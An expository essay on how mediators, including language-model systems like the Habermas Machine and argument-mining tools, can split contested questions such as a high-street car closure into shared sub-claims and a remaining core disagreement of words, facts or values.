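# Splitting a contested question into shared claims and a remaining conflict

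## Why one statement for everyone can fail, and what splitting the question offers

A contested question is one that groups of informed people answer in opposed ways, such as whether a country should lower its voting age or whether a town should close its high street to cars. People who disagree on such a question but have to act together often turn to a mediator. The mediator may try to write a consensus statement, which is a text for the whole group to endorse. Or the mediator may use decomposition, which means splitting the question into sub-claims and working out how they bear on each other. A sub-claim is a single statement that a person can accept or reject without taking a view on the rest. Decomposition lets the mediator record what every side accepts and say openly what remains in dispute.

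Lawyers, diplomats and community mediators sought single statements that everyone could accept, and also split contested questions into parts, long before computers could help. Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, can now do much of the drafting and sorting. The best-known experiment with a language model as mediator aimed for a single statement.

### How a language model writes a consensus statement

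Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, described a system they named the Habermas Machine, after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. The system works like a caucus mediator, who meets each party in private and then makes a proposal, so the participants never address each other.

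A round starts with a question such as "should we lower the voting age to 16?". Each member of a group, usually of five, gets five minutes to write a short paragraph with a position and, typically, a reason for it. A generative model then drafts sixteen candidate statements from all the paragraphs. The team built this model by further training Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model, on group statements that earlier participants had rated highly.

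A second, smaller model then estimates how each member would rank the sixteen drafts. The team trained it on real rankings, which they broke up into pairs, and fitted what statisticians call a Bradley–Terry model. Every draft $s$ gets a score $r_i(s)$ for person $i$, and the probability that this person prefers draft $a$ to draft $b$ is

$$P_i(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r_i(a)}}{e^{r_i(a)} + e^{r_i(b)}}.$$

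Equal scores give an even chance, and a wide gap gives near certainty. Sorting the sixteen scores yields one predicted ballot for each person.

The system counts these ballots by the Schulze method, a ranked-choice rule under which a draft wins if it beats every other draft head to head. If the drafts beat each other in a circle, the rule compares the strongest chains of wins. Near-identical drafts do not split the vote, which matters when one model has written them all. Every ballot has equal weight, but other voting rules would give a minority more protection.

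Up to this point, no participant has voted. The system repeats the simulated election to produce several winning statements, which the participants rate and rank. Each participant then writes a private critique of the top-ranked statement, the initial winner. The generative model drafts revised statements from the opinions, the initial winner and the critiques. The simulated election runs again, and the participants vote again. Finally, they choose between the initial winner and the revised one. The whole round takes about fifteen minutes.

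### What the experiments found

The experiments had 5,734 participants, adults living in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. They trained these mediators and promised them a generous bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%, a modest lead over amateurs. The comparison left out the critique phase, so it covered only first drafts. The machine's statements were longer (126 words on average against 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the team adjusted for length.

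The critiques helped. In the three main groups of participants, 64% to 68% of final choices went to the revised statement. To check that people didn't prefer it simply because they had put work into it, the team recruited 245 more participants, had all of them write critiques, and withheld the critiques from one version of the system. The groups gave higher rankings to the statements that drew on their critiques.

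The researchers also asked whether people ended up closer together. Before and after the discussions, members said how far they agreed with a plain position such as "taxes are too high". The group agreement index is the distance between the two camps:

$$G = |\,\%\text{ who agree} - \%\text{ who disagree}\,|.$$

A group of five scores 20 if it splits three to two, 60 if it splits four to one, and 100 if it is unanimous. The index rose by about eight points on average. When one person in a three-to-two group joins the majority, that group's score rises by 40 points, so the average increase is roughly equal to one such switch in every five groups. In the first main cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

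Agreement did not change among 372 people who only read and rated each other's written opinions, with no mediator. But an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in the rounds where the human mediator's statement had won, so the convergence may be due more to the procedure of private mediation than to the machine.

Finally, the team ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population in age, ethnicity and other respects. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them the team found some evidence that opinion moved in the same direction across groups. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while opinion on Brexit did not move.

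The team collected the data for these results in 2023, and language models have improved a great deal since. Participants must still read, write and come back as a discussion develops, so *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate in their place. It also contrasts the single consensus statement with Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's short statements and software groups the voters to show the pattern of disagreement.

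*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well language models represent everyone in a large group. It had 18 models summarise opinions from the American public, up to 1,000 at a time. Contributors were asked whether their view differed from that of most people in the country, and a trained judge model scored how well each summary captured each opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1. All 18 models did worse at capturing the opinions of people who said their view differed. The gap reached 0.08 on tariff policy and was about 0.02 on a more open question about how AI changes people's lives. These gaps are small, but they are not noise, since a similar random division produced a difference of only 0.001 to 0.002. The judge model matched human ratings only moderately (a correlation of about 0.48), and the study tested summaries, which nobody had to endorse.

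### Where the single statement breaks down

Some disagreements suit a single statement. If the townspeople differ only over how many hours a day the high street should close, their views fall along a line, and a skilled writer can look for a point on it that most of them could accept. The evidence that the Habermas Machine finds such points also comes from placing texts along a line. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured where it fell between "no" and "yes" on the question. Of the group statements, 96% fell within the range of the group's own opinions. Using the same method, they estimated that the first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, equal to the minority's average share of the group, and that the revised statements gave them a weight of 0.36.

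This tells against the suspicion that the system simply copies the majority. But it is evidence about one axis, and many disputes have several.

Suppose the plan for the high street also has to deal with deliveries, a bus route, disabled parking and a new car park, making five clauses in all. If nine people in ten can live with each clause, and their objections fall independently, then only $0.9^5$, or 59%, can live with the whole text. With a single clause, 90% can. A human or machine writer whose only aim is endorsement therefore gains by leaving things out. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), much the same team, warn in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that aiming for endorsement in very large groups might lead to "short, bland statements that say little of substance". So far this is only a worry, since the statements in groups of five were informative.

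The problem is worse when one side's gain is the other's loss. The cost of the car park is fixed, so the households must pay whatever the shops do not. A draft can either divide the bill at somebody's expense or leave the question open. If everyone in the group then gets an equal vote on the drafts, the larger side can expect to get the division it prefers.

The search for a single statement can produce one that sides with the majority, one that is vague, or none that everyone accepts. The experiments show partial signs of the first and last outcomes. Across the main cohorts, the initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%, so opinion drifted towards the majority overall, even though the statements had given the minority extra weight. Outside raters thought the machine's statements captured the majority view better than the human ones did, but saw no difference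 in whether they included the minority view. Brexit is an example of a dispute where the process did not bring agreement. Nothing was at stake in these experiments, and Tessler, Evans and colleagues leave open whether people would take part in good faith if real political decisions depended on the outcome, or would misstate their opinions to pull the statement their way.

A more capable model will write better drafts and predict the ballots more accurately, but it cannot find a statement that is both definite and acceptable to everyone if none exists.

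### Splitting the question

The fourth option is to stop asking for one text about the whole question. Suppose the town has 80 residents who do not keep shops and 20 shopkeepers, and a mediator asks all of them about the closure itself and about three sub-claims taken from the argument over it. The answers might come out like this:

| Claim | Residents who accept it (of 80) | Shopkeepers who accept it (of 20) | Everyone (of 100) |
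|---|---|---|---|
| The town should close the high street to cars | 78 | 2 | 80 |
| Shops need van access before opening time | 60 | 18 | 78 |
| Closing the street would cut the shops' takings | 16 | 17 | 33 |
| Safer walking is worth a loss of takings | 70 | 4 | 74 |

The closure has the most support overall, though almost no shopkeeper wants it. Van access has slightly less support overall, but most members of both groups accept it. A sub-claim that a majority of each opposed group accepts is a bridging claim; an overall majority is not enough. The dispute over takings is factual, and a trial month might help settle it. The remaining conflict would then be whether safety is worth the loss.

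That remainder is the core, the disagreement left after people have settled or set aside their disputes over words and facts. It is irreducible only relative to the decompositions people have tried so far, so someone could still split it further. For example, both groups might tolerate a 5% loss and reject a 30% loss, and then much of what looked like a clash of values would become a question of degree.

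The mediator can still write a statement at the end, but for a different purpose. Tessler, Evans and colleagues themselves suggest the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". The second half is the flag, where readers learn what is still in dispute and, if the mediator does the work properly, between whom.

### Older roots in conflict resolution

Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, argued for splitting disputes in his 1964 essay "Fractionating Conflict", which Joan Bondurant later reprinted in the collection *Conflict*. Fisher observed that countries use arms only over issues, so "issue control" might matter more than arms control. He thought that governments had considerable choice over how large to make an issue, and he measured its size in five ways: who the parties are, what physical thing they want, what principle they invoke, what precedent a settlement would set for the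 substance of later disputes, and what precedent it would set for how countries settle them.

Each of these can be made smaller. Two governments can treat a quarrel between their citizens as a dispute between individuals rather than between states. A country can keep its principles without insisting that its opponent give up theirs, and can argue only about whether a principle applies to the case at hand. Fisher expected that parties who take issues one at a time would be more likely to decide each on its merits. They could make progress on some issues while others wait, and they would avoid the stalemate in which every concession feels like a loss in a larger conflict.

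*Getting to Peace* (2016), a study of Fisher's scholarship, traces the negotiation handbook that made him famous directly to his work on international crises. That handbook, *Getting to Yes* (Fisher and Ury, first published in 1981), tells negotiators to focus on interests rather than positions. A position is what a person demands, and an interest is the reason for demanding it. Teachers of negotiation often explain this with two children who quarrel over an orange. A parent who considers only their positions cuts it in half, but one who asks why each child wants it learns that one means to eat the fruit and the other needs the peel for an art project, so both can have all they want. The question splits "I want the orange" into a claim on the flesh and a claim on the peel, which do not conflict. This resolves the quarrel only because the children want different parts. If both wanted to eat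 the fruit, the conflict would remain.

Heidi and Guy Burgess, who have spent years on conflicts that resist settlement, draw a distinction between core and overlaying factors that can be applied to the hungry children. They taught this distinction, which borrows an image from geology, in a video lesson (Burgess and Burgess, 2016) and returned to it in 2025 in their newsletter, *Beyond Intractability*. The core factors are what a conflict is fundamentally about: interests, needs such as security and recognition, rights, values, identity and high stakes. The second part of the newsletter account lists six overlaying factors: bad framing, misunderstanding, unfair or distrusted procedures, disagreement about facts, escalation, and the belief that one cannot work with the enemy. These can hide the core completely, and they make it seem bigger than it is, but they are much easier to reduce.

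The Burgesses' core is wider than the one in the high street example because it includes interests, which people can often trade. The Burgesses regard most of the rest of the core as non-negotiable, since people do not bargain over who they are or whether they feel safe.

### Whether splitting helps or conceals

One can draw two opposed conclusions from this. The favourable one, which follows Fisher and the Burgesses, is that most of a quarrel is overlay on a core disagreement. Splitting the question removes the overlay piece by piece, and the remaining conflict is smaller and clearer than the parties feared. Tessler, Evans and colleagues add that a group that knows exactly where it differs is better prepared for a vote or a negotiation. Even if the core disagreement remains, the parties stop fighting about the rest.

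Splitting a question can hide the conflict. A mediator could truthfully list a dozen things on which residents and shopkeepers agree and mention only in the last line that they disagree about closing the street. A hurried reader would think the dispute was nearly settled. Whoever chooses the sub-claims also strongly influences how much agreement appears. Critics already raise related objections to the single statement. Some say that such systems manufacture consensus, and *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that aiming for consensus may be at odds with deliberation itself. These objections may also apply to a list of shared claims that mentions the conflict only at the end.

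Some of the arguments against splitting come from Fisher, who called fractionation often but not always wise. He noted that the narrower the point, the more likely it is that any change will benefit only one party. Several countries negotiating over a single radio frequency will probably fail to agree, but they may succeed if they negotiate over enough frequencies for each to get one. In the high street dispute, a mediator who treats the car park bill separately may remove the only thing the residents could have offered the shopkeepers in return for the closure.

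## Turning a dispute into a map of claims

Before the mediator can decide whether to treat the car park bill separately, somebody has to set out what people have claimed about the closure and how those claims relate to one another. The usual tool is an argument map, a diagram in which each link shows that one claim supports or attacks another. Several formats exist, and the choice of format determines which parts of the dispute can appear on the map.

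### Three formats

In 1970 Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed a format that starts from a question. *BCause* (Anastasiou and De Liddo, 2025) describes its three parts: issues are the topics under discussion, positions are stances on an issue, and arguments are the evidence and reasoning for or against a position. For the high street, the issue might be "What should the town do about cars?", with "close the street", "close it at weekends" and "leave it open" as positions. The format allows more than two answers, which helps a mediator looking for a way to settle the dispute. But it doesn't show why a reason counts, or how much. MIT's Deliberatorium, a mapping platform described in *The Medium is the Message* (Klein, 2025), partly fills this gap by having users also list the criteria for a good answer and rate the importance of each criterion and the strength of each argument.

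The philosopher Stephen Toulmin's format breaks a single argument into parts. The claim is what the speaker wants others to accept, the grounds are the facts the speaker offers for it, and the warrant is the rule that leads from the grounds to the claim. If a shopkeeper says "the closure would cut our takings, so the town shouldn't do it", the warrant is something like "the town shouldn't make changes that cost shops money". Residents may accept the grounds but reject the warrant, a disagreement that a list of pros and cons would miss. However, *GroundWork* (2026) notes that source documents often leave warrants unstated. The format also has no place for rival answers to the same question.

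A graph of support and attack represents each claim as a point, with one kind of arrow for support and another for attack. It suits long debates, where people attack each other's attacks, but its plain form leaves out the warrant and so doesn't distinguish an objection to a premise from an objection to the step from premise to conclusion. Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, illustrate both with the argument "The lawn is wet. Therefore, it rained." An opponent can reply that the lawn isn't wet, or that the sprinkler ran overnight. The sprinkler reply is an undercut, which accepts the premise but attacks the step to the conclusion. A resident who says the council would make up any lost takings undercuts the shopkeeper's argument in the same way. Pirozelli and colleagues draw an undercut as an arrow to the step itself. The prompt in *Graphionale*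 (2026) limits the model to support links, which are enough to show one author's reasoning, but a map of a dispute also needs attacks.

Some graphs also carry numbers. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, gave each proposal before the European Parliament a starting strength of 0.5 and each argument from a speech 0.2. Two supporting arguments of strengths $v_1$ and $v_2$ combine to $v_1 + v_2 - v_1 v_2$, further ones join in the same way, and so do attacks. With combined support $S$ and combined attack $A$, the proposal's strength becomes

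$$0.5 + 0.5\,(S - A).$$

Two arguments for and one against give $S = 0.36$, $A = 0.2$ and a strength of 0.58. But the formula can hide a large imbalance in a long debate. With twenty arguments for and forty against, both totals are close to 1 and the strength is 0.49, which looks like an even balance. Readers therefore need the number of arguments as well as the score.

### From a remark to the map

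Language models can now build these maps from ordinary speech. They do it badly in one pass because they fail to maintain the structure, so Pirozelli and colleagues use a separate prompt for each step. A shopkeeper's remark at a public meeting illustrates what can go wrong in the process: "I'd put up with it if vans could get in before nine, but they can't expect us to pay for everyone else's safer walk."

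The first choice is which text to start from. A summary is shorter than a transcript, but it may leave out the objections. Cunningham and colleagues had two Claude models summarise parliamentary debates, then built graphs from the summaries. For one provision, about better regulation, the graph from the larger model's summary had six attacks and the graph from the smaller model's had one. The provision's strength was 0.47 in the full debate and 0.89 in the smaller model's version. Some of the difference comes from the flattening formula, which affects a short summary less. But the average share of favourable arguments, which doesn't depend on the formula, also rose in that debate, from 50% to 65%.

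The model then segments the text, marking the passages that contain arguments. Pirozelli and colleagues tested their system on 42 short arguments from a textbook. About 80% of the passages it marked matched those marked by the textbook's author, and it found 73% of the author's passages. Many mismatches were harmless, since the system had joined two sentences that the author kept apart. On other collections, the team counted a passage as correct only if its boundaries matched exactly, and the F1 score, which combines these two measures, fell to 60% for medical abstracts and 33% for student essays. For a mediator, a missed passage matters more than a boundary that is a few words off, because the passage may contain someone's only objection.

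Extracting claims from the passage raises the question of how finely to split it.

| Split | Claims on the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Too coarse | The shops can accept the closure if vans get in before nine, but they shouldn't have to pay for safer walking. | Two disputes in one claim. A resident who agrees about the vans but not about the payment can't answer. |
| Workable | The shops can accept the closure if vans get in before nine. / The shops shouldn't have to pay for safer walking. | People can accept one and reject the other. |
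| Too fine | The closure is tolerable. / Vans could get in before nine. / The shops would pay. / Walking would be safer. | The condition and the complaint have both gone, and a critic looks like a supporter. |

Models make both mistakes. In fact-checking, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that the system repeatedly treated a composite claim as one unit and accepted it on evidence for only part of it. *Belief Engine* (2026) fed 100 single arguments to an extractor, which split 20 of them into several claims, returned one claim for 77 and found none in three. The extractor was much better at identifying which side an argument took. Its strongest claim was correctly marked as for or against in 94 of the 97 cases where it found any. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that software that assumes every claim is verifiable may also extract examples and hypotheticals.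 "Vans could get in before nine" is one such hypothetical.

How finely to split claims depends on the purpose. For a mediator, a sensible rule is to split a claim when someone could accept one part and reject the other, and to stop before the parts mean something the person who made the claim wouldn't recognise.

Even the workable claims needed context that the remark doesn't contain. "It" is the closure and "us" is the shopkeepers, but "pay" could refer to lost takings or to the car park bill. Splitting removes words from their context, and *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) describes how decontextualisation adds back enough information for each claim to stand alone. If the model adds too little, people can't tell what they are voting on. If it guesses wrongly, it attributes to the shopkeeper a claim about the car park that he didn't intend. The error rate is low on factual text. In *Fine-Grained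 Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers on subjects such as biography. They found one factual error and 13 claims (3.2%) that readers couldn't understand without the original. Remarks at a public meeting are probably harder to decontextualise because they include half-sentences and sarcasm.

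Other shopkeepers will have said something similar, so the next step is to merge paraphrases. *Argument Collapse* (2026) used a strict rule, which connected only equivalent sub-arguments, and a loose one, which also connected those that overlapped strongly. A strict rule leaves many near-duplicates on the map, while a loose one can link different claims in a chain. For example, "the shops shouldn't pay" overlaps with "the council should compensate the shops", which overlaps with "the council should raise taxes to compensate the shops". All three end up as one claim, although many people who hold the first would reject the last. For 30 debates, comparing every pair took 294,765 judgements and cost about $300.

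The next step is to supply the unstated premises. People leave a premise out because they assume everyone shares it, or because they would rather nobody examined it. The shopkeeper's might be "whoever benefits from a change should pay for it", or the narrower "nobody should lose income for a benefit they didn't ask for". A model that supplies the broad version makes his argument easier to attack than it was. Two annotators rated the premises supplied by Pirozelli and colleagues' system 2.86 out of 3 on average, but they were judging whether the premises suited the text, and only the speaker can confirm that he holds them. The system couldn't handle unstated conclusions at all, which matters here because the shopkeeper never says whether he is for or against the closure.

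Linking the claims is harder still. For a test on European Parliament debates, Cunningham and colleagues had experts in EU politics label 481 pairs of arguments as support, attack or neither. Two experts labelled each pair and agreed 76.6% of the time; a third settled the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the settled labels 74% of the time, while a small Llama model trained on eight collections of arguments matched them only 21% of the time. Agreement between experts and accuracy against settled labels are different measures, but they suggest that much of the difficulty is in the task rather than in the model. Newer models may do better, up to the point where the experts themselves disagree. In 2026 *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* still held that extracting arguments from text had no robust solution, and *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*,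 which covers models up to GPT-5.2, called it an open question how far models can reproduce human labels.

Some wrong links are easy to spot, such as those in which speakers attack their own arguments. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) compared simply asking a model for the link with a method that also uses the model's probabilities and draws a link only if one type is more likely than the other two combined. Using the probabilities reduced the share of attack links that were self-attacks from 17.75% to 7.17%. The share of support links between different speakers also fell, from 14.93% to 1.08%, which the study presents as another gain. This second result is less welcome for a mediator, who is looking for concessions, because support for an opponent's claim may be a genuine one. Building the map more than once also helps, because Pirozelli and colleagues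 saw considerable variation between runs on the same text, and a person can check the links that appear in only some runs.

Finally, the mapmaker has to trace each claim to its speaker so that readers can later tell which side accepts it. Identifying who spoke is easier than identifying who agreed. In the civic transcripts behind *Point of Order* (2025), human checkers picked the labelled speaker for 98.5% of utterances. But in *Extracting Value, Value Tension, and Points of Agreement From Deliberation*, a bachelor's thesis that used small models, Singh (2026) found while tuning the prompts that the model often reported a consensus without endorsement from several speakers. The evidence is slight, and the two human coders overlapped only about half the time (an F1 score of roughly 0.5), but the error is serious for a mediator, and nobody can catch it if the map has lost the speakers' names.

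### Recording each person's stance

A graph shows how claims bear on each other. To compare people, one can use a table of their stances on the same concepts. *From Argumentation to Deliberation* (Plenz, Heinisch and colleagues, 2025) calls each row of such a table a Perspectivized Stance Vector. It records an arguer's stance on each concept as 1 (in favour), 0 (neutral) or −1 (against).

The paper's example is a ban on hunting. Each arguer's vector gives their positions on hunting for food, sustainability, eating meat and trophy hunting, in that order. One vector is (1, 1, 1, −1) and the other is (−1, 1, 0, −1). The arguers disagree about hunting for food, but both favour sustainability and oppose trophy hunting. They neither agree nor disagree about eating meat, since the second arguer takes no side. The paper suggests a compromise that bans trophy hunting and limits other hunting to a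 sustainable amount.

The software chooses the list by matching sentences to ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts, and keeping the concepts that one side uses much more than the other. Here again, a concept can be too coarse, as "hunting" is for the first arguer, who favours one kind and opposes another. Human annotators judged 90% of the concepts relevant, but only 53% neither too broad nor too narrow. Filtering the list with ChatGPT raised the second figure to 75%, but also removed a quarter of the suitable concepts.

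GPT-4o then predicted the stances, with an average F1 score of 50%, or 56% on concepts at a suitable level of detail. It often mislabelled neutral people as opponents, which can make them appear to disagree with supporters and agree with actual opponents.

Because single predictions are so shaky, the best method keeps the model's probabilities. If it gives two arguers probabilities $p^+$ and $q^+$ of being in favour of a concept, and $p^-$ and $q^-$ of being against it, their agreement score is

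$$p^+ q^+ + p^- q^-.$$

Two neutral people therefore score low, as they should. Plenz and colleagues tested how well such scores rank pairs of arguments, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores reached 0.76 for disagreement and 0.62 for agreement, while GPT-4o, asked to compare the arguments directly, reached 0.69 and 0.62. The test used only ten arguments for each of five topics. Still, both methods detected agreement less well than disagreement, which is awkward for a mediator looking for common ground.

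A shared stance on a concept is also a weaker form of agreement than a shared sub-claim. Hunters and environmentalists who both favour "sustainability" may have different quotas in mind. The method did find a more definite agreement in the hunting debate, where arguments from both groups opposed poaching.

### Whether people can use the maps

Because of these error rates, developers usually keep a person in charge. BCause, a discussion platform from the Open University, turns meeting transcripts into issues, positions and arguments. De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum (2026), in *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy*, describe how a model proposes the structure and a human curator edits it, then approves its place in the online discussion. The platform's policy recommendations link back to the speakers' words.

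The moderator's settings affect the map as much as the model does. In the 2025 version, a moderator can ask for three to ten positions per issue and one to four arguments per position, and can adjust the balance between support and opposition. A moderator can therefore get a balanced map from a lopsided meeting, or a third position where the speakers had only two. Anastasiou and De Liddo left statistical checks of the maps' accuracy to future work.

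Another option is to let people correct the map while they write. *Guided Sensemaking* (Bhatia, Parent and colleagues, 2026) proposes a platform in which one AI agent maps a participant's draft and a second asks questions about its gaps. When the participant submits the text, a third merges it into the group's map and keeps the links to the contributors. In the paper's example, a student writes that collaborative documents can be very confusing, "especially spreadsheets with many rows and columns", and the map records "Collaborative editing is confusing". This leaves out the spreadsheets and turns a complaint about documents into one about editing, but the student can correct it before anyone else sees it. The team has not yet evaluated the design.

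Anastasiou and De Liddo (2023), in an earlier paper also called *BCause*, wrote that older mapping tools had struggled to spread, mainly because they were hard to use and left little room for storytelling. They proposed a simpler map with direct replies and a slider for degrees of agreement. They compared several versions with a plain chat feed, using 216 paid online workers in groups of 18, and reported less polarisation and a more cohesive discussion with the structured versions. But the task was short and required only two contributions.

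Thousands of people have used the Deliberatorium since 2007, including at Intel and in the Italian Democratic Party, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's entry *The Deliberatorium* (2021), although the entry now lists it as inactive. Klein, Spada and Paulson compared it with an ordinary forum when supporters of a large party discussed how to reform an electoral law. Users found the map less intuitive and less fluid, but they were about as active, interacted more and were more respectful.

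Klein later ran a randomised trial on newspaper articles, in which more than 400 people used the map and more than 400 used a forum, both without moderators. The map users wrote 812 posts and the forum users 915, so the stricter format reduced activity only slightly. An automatic toxicity rating, from 0 to 1, averaged 0.14 for the map and 0.19 for the forum, and highly toxic posts were twice as common in the forum. The rating is crude (Klein notes that it misses sarcasm), and both groups were fairly polite to begin with. People can evidently write in a map and behave somewhat better when they do, but the trial did not test whether they could read one well enough to find the claims that both sides accept.

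## Telling disputes about words, facts and values apart

An argument map can show that a resident and a shopkeeper disagree about a claim without showing whether they use a word in different senses, expect different results or want different things. Özgecan Koçak, who studies how organisations make decisions, recommends a different remedy for each kind of disagreement. In an April 2026 interview with Emory Business, she gave the example of two people who can't agree whether to invest in a company. If "growth" means new countries to one and more staff to the other, they should ask each other more questions. If they agree on what growth is but not on what produces it, they should look for evidence. If one values profit and the other market share, they will have to bargain.

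Choosing the wrong remedy can waste money. For example, surveying the shops' takings won't settle the dispute if both sides already expect the same loss and disagree only about whether it is acceptable.

### Disputes about words

David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some word in it means. He starts from a puzzle of William James's, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk is always between them. The puzzle is whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means being north, east, south and west of it in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, then to one side, then behind it. People who see this distinction have nothing left to argue about.

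James settled the matter with two definitions, but people often can't define the words they use. Chalmers therefore proposes a method of elimination, which doesn't need definitions. The parties stop using the contested word and its obvious synonyms. They then look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about something other than the word, and they can argue about the new sentence instead. Otherwise, the dispute was probably verbal, with one important exception.

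Roughly, a leftover disagreement counts as part of the original one only if settling it either way would lead reasonable people to settle the original question the same way. Chalmers also rules out sentences that meet this condition only by fixing the meaning of the banned word. For example, people who argue over whether Pluto is a planet may also disagree about whether astronomers should choose the most useful terms for science, but that only brings back the question of how to use "planet".

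When people disagree about what something is, Chalmers gives each side's answer its own label. Suppose one philosopher says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says that it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. The first ability is labelled freedom₁ and the second freedom₂. If the two philosophers then disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂, their dispute is real. If they agree about what each ability is worth and what it makes possible, they were only disagreeing about which one to call "freedom".

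Mediators should try this on agreements too, because people can agree in words only. Residents and shopkeepers may both accept that any closure must be "fair to the shops". If they restate this without the word "fair", the residents might say that the shops should get a year's notice, and the shopkeepers might say that the shops should get compensation. The sub-claim looked like a bridging claim but is really two claims, and each group may reject the other's.

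Cohnitz (2020) points out in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over, so mistakenly calling a dispute merely verbal dismisses a real grievance. Some disputes matter even when they are correctly judged to be verbal. Chalmers mentions laws and contracts, where the meaning of a word can decide what happens to people. For example, if a town bans all vehicles except "deliveries", whether a plumber can drive in with a van full of tools depends on what counts as a delivery.

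### Disputes about facts and values

Charles Stevenson (1963), in *Facts and Values*, distinguished two kinds of disagreement. People disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true, like doctors who blame an illness on different causes. They disagree in attitude when one favours something that the other opposes, or favours less, and no outcome would satisfy both, like friends who want to eat at different restaurants. In both cases, neither person is content to leave the other's view alone. A belief about somebody's attitude is still a factual belief, so a mediator can check the claim "most shopkeepers oppose the closure" by asking the shopkeepers.

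Arguments about what is right usually involve disagreement in both belief and attitude. In Stevenson's main example, a union says a company ought to pay higher wages and the company disagrees. They may also disagree about the cost of living or the company's earnings. But their disagreement in attitude determines which beliefs are relevant. If the company observes that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will call this irrelevant, since it is unlikely to change anyone's mind about wages now. The disagreement in attitude also determines when the argument ends. The argument continues if the two sides agree on every fact but still want different wages. If the company comes to favor the higher wage, the union will drop the subject of living costs, even if they still disagree about them.

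A mediator can test what kind of disagreement this is by asking each side to suppose that the other is right about the facts. If either side would then change its conclusion, the disagreement depends at least partly on belief. If neither would, they disagree in attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* gives Stevenson's example of a boy, John, who agrees with his mother that football is dangerous but wants to play anyway.

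The answers need careful interpretation, because attitudes also influence beliefs. Late-night drinkers who want one more beer may persuade themselves that the pub is still open. A shopkeeper who hates the idea of the closure may likewise persuade himself that it will cause heavy losses. If he meets every reassuring figure with a new factual objection, he probably minds something other than the figures.

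Philosophers dispute whether moral disagreement is a clash of attitudes. As Tersman (2022) explains, some hold that people who disagree about eating meat have incompatible beliefs, just like people who disagree about the age of the Earth. *A Normative Theory of Disagreement* criticizes Stevenson's account and adds the condition that people with different attitudes disagree only if, given a project they share, at least one of them has reason to change their attitude. A mediator can leave this dispute open, because someone who thinks there is a true answer about eating meat can still accept that another nutrition survey won't provide it.

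### The tests applied to one question

Suppose a shopkeeper says that closing the high street would be unfair to the shops, and a resident denies it.

The mediator first forbids the word "closing". The shopkeeper had used it to mean that no vehicle could enter at any hour, while the resident meant that private cars would have to stay out from ten until six. Both reject the round-the-clock ban, so that part of the quarrel was about the word. They still disagree about the daytime ban on private cars.

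The mediator then bans the word "unfair". The shopkeeper says that the shops would lose a fifth of their takings, and that this is too much to ask of them for other people's safety. The resident says that they would lose hardly anything, and that a safer street is worth some loss anyway. The dispute over the size of the loss is about a fact that nobody in the town has measured. *Beyond Natural Language* (He and Liu, 2026) describes software for checking research claims that labels a claim a "gap" when it lacks complete support, and "contested" only when rival arguments about it are deadlocked. The size of the loss is a gap, so a trial month might help settle it, but more debate won't.

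To see what a trial could achieve, let $L$ be the loss of takings that a person expects and $M$ the largest loss that he or she would accept for a safer street. In this simple picture, a person supports the closure if

$$L \le M.$$

The difference between the two people's $L$ is a disagreement in belief, and the difference between their $M$ is a disagreement in attitude. Here are some possible figures:

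| | Loss expected ($L$) | Largest acceptable loss ($M$) | View before the trial | View if the trial shows a 10% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | 2% | 15% | For | For |
| Shopkeeper | 20% | 5% | Against | Against |

The trial shows that both of them were wrong about the facts, but neither changes their conclusion. The shopkeeper would have accepted the closure if the loss had been 5% or less, and the resident would have opposed it if the loss had been above 15%. For any loss in between, they agree on the facts and still disagree about whether to close the street. Stevenson similarly concludes that science can settle disputes about values only to the extent that shared beliefs would lead people to shared attitudes, and that people usually don't know that extent at the start of an argument.

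### Bedrock disputes

After the trial, the shopkeeper and the resident agree the loss is 10%. They still disagree about whether the shops should bear it, so the mediator now bans "should". The shopkeeper says making the shops bear it would be wrong, or that nobody has the right to ask it of him. These are other ways of saying the same thing, so the mediator bans them too. Once the mediator has banned all the moral words, the two can no longer state any disagreement.

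They clearly weren't arguing about a word, since the cars will either come down the street or not, even though the rule for verbal disputes implies that they were. Chalmers calls this exception to the rule vocabulary exhaustion: the parties still disagree but have no other words in which to state their disagreement. He calls a dispute bedrock when it is substantive and the method of elimination can find no other dispute underneath it. In his own moral example, a follower of Kant and a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, may agree on every non-moral property of an act and still disagree about whether it is right.

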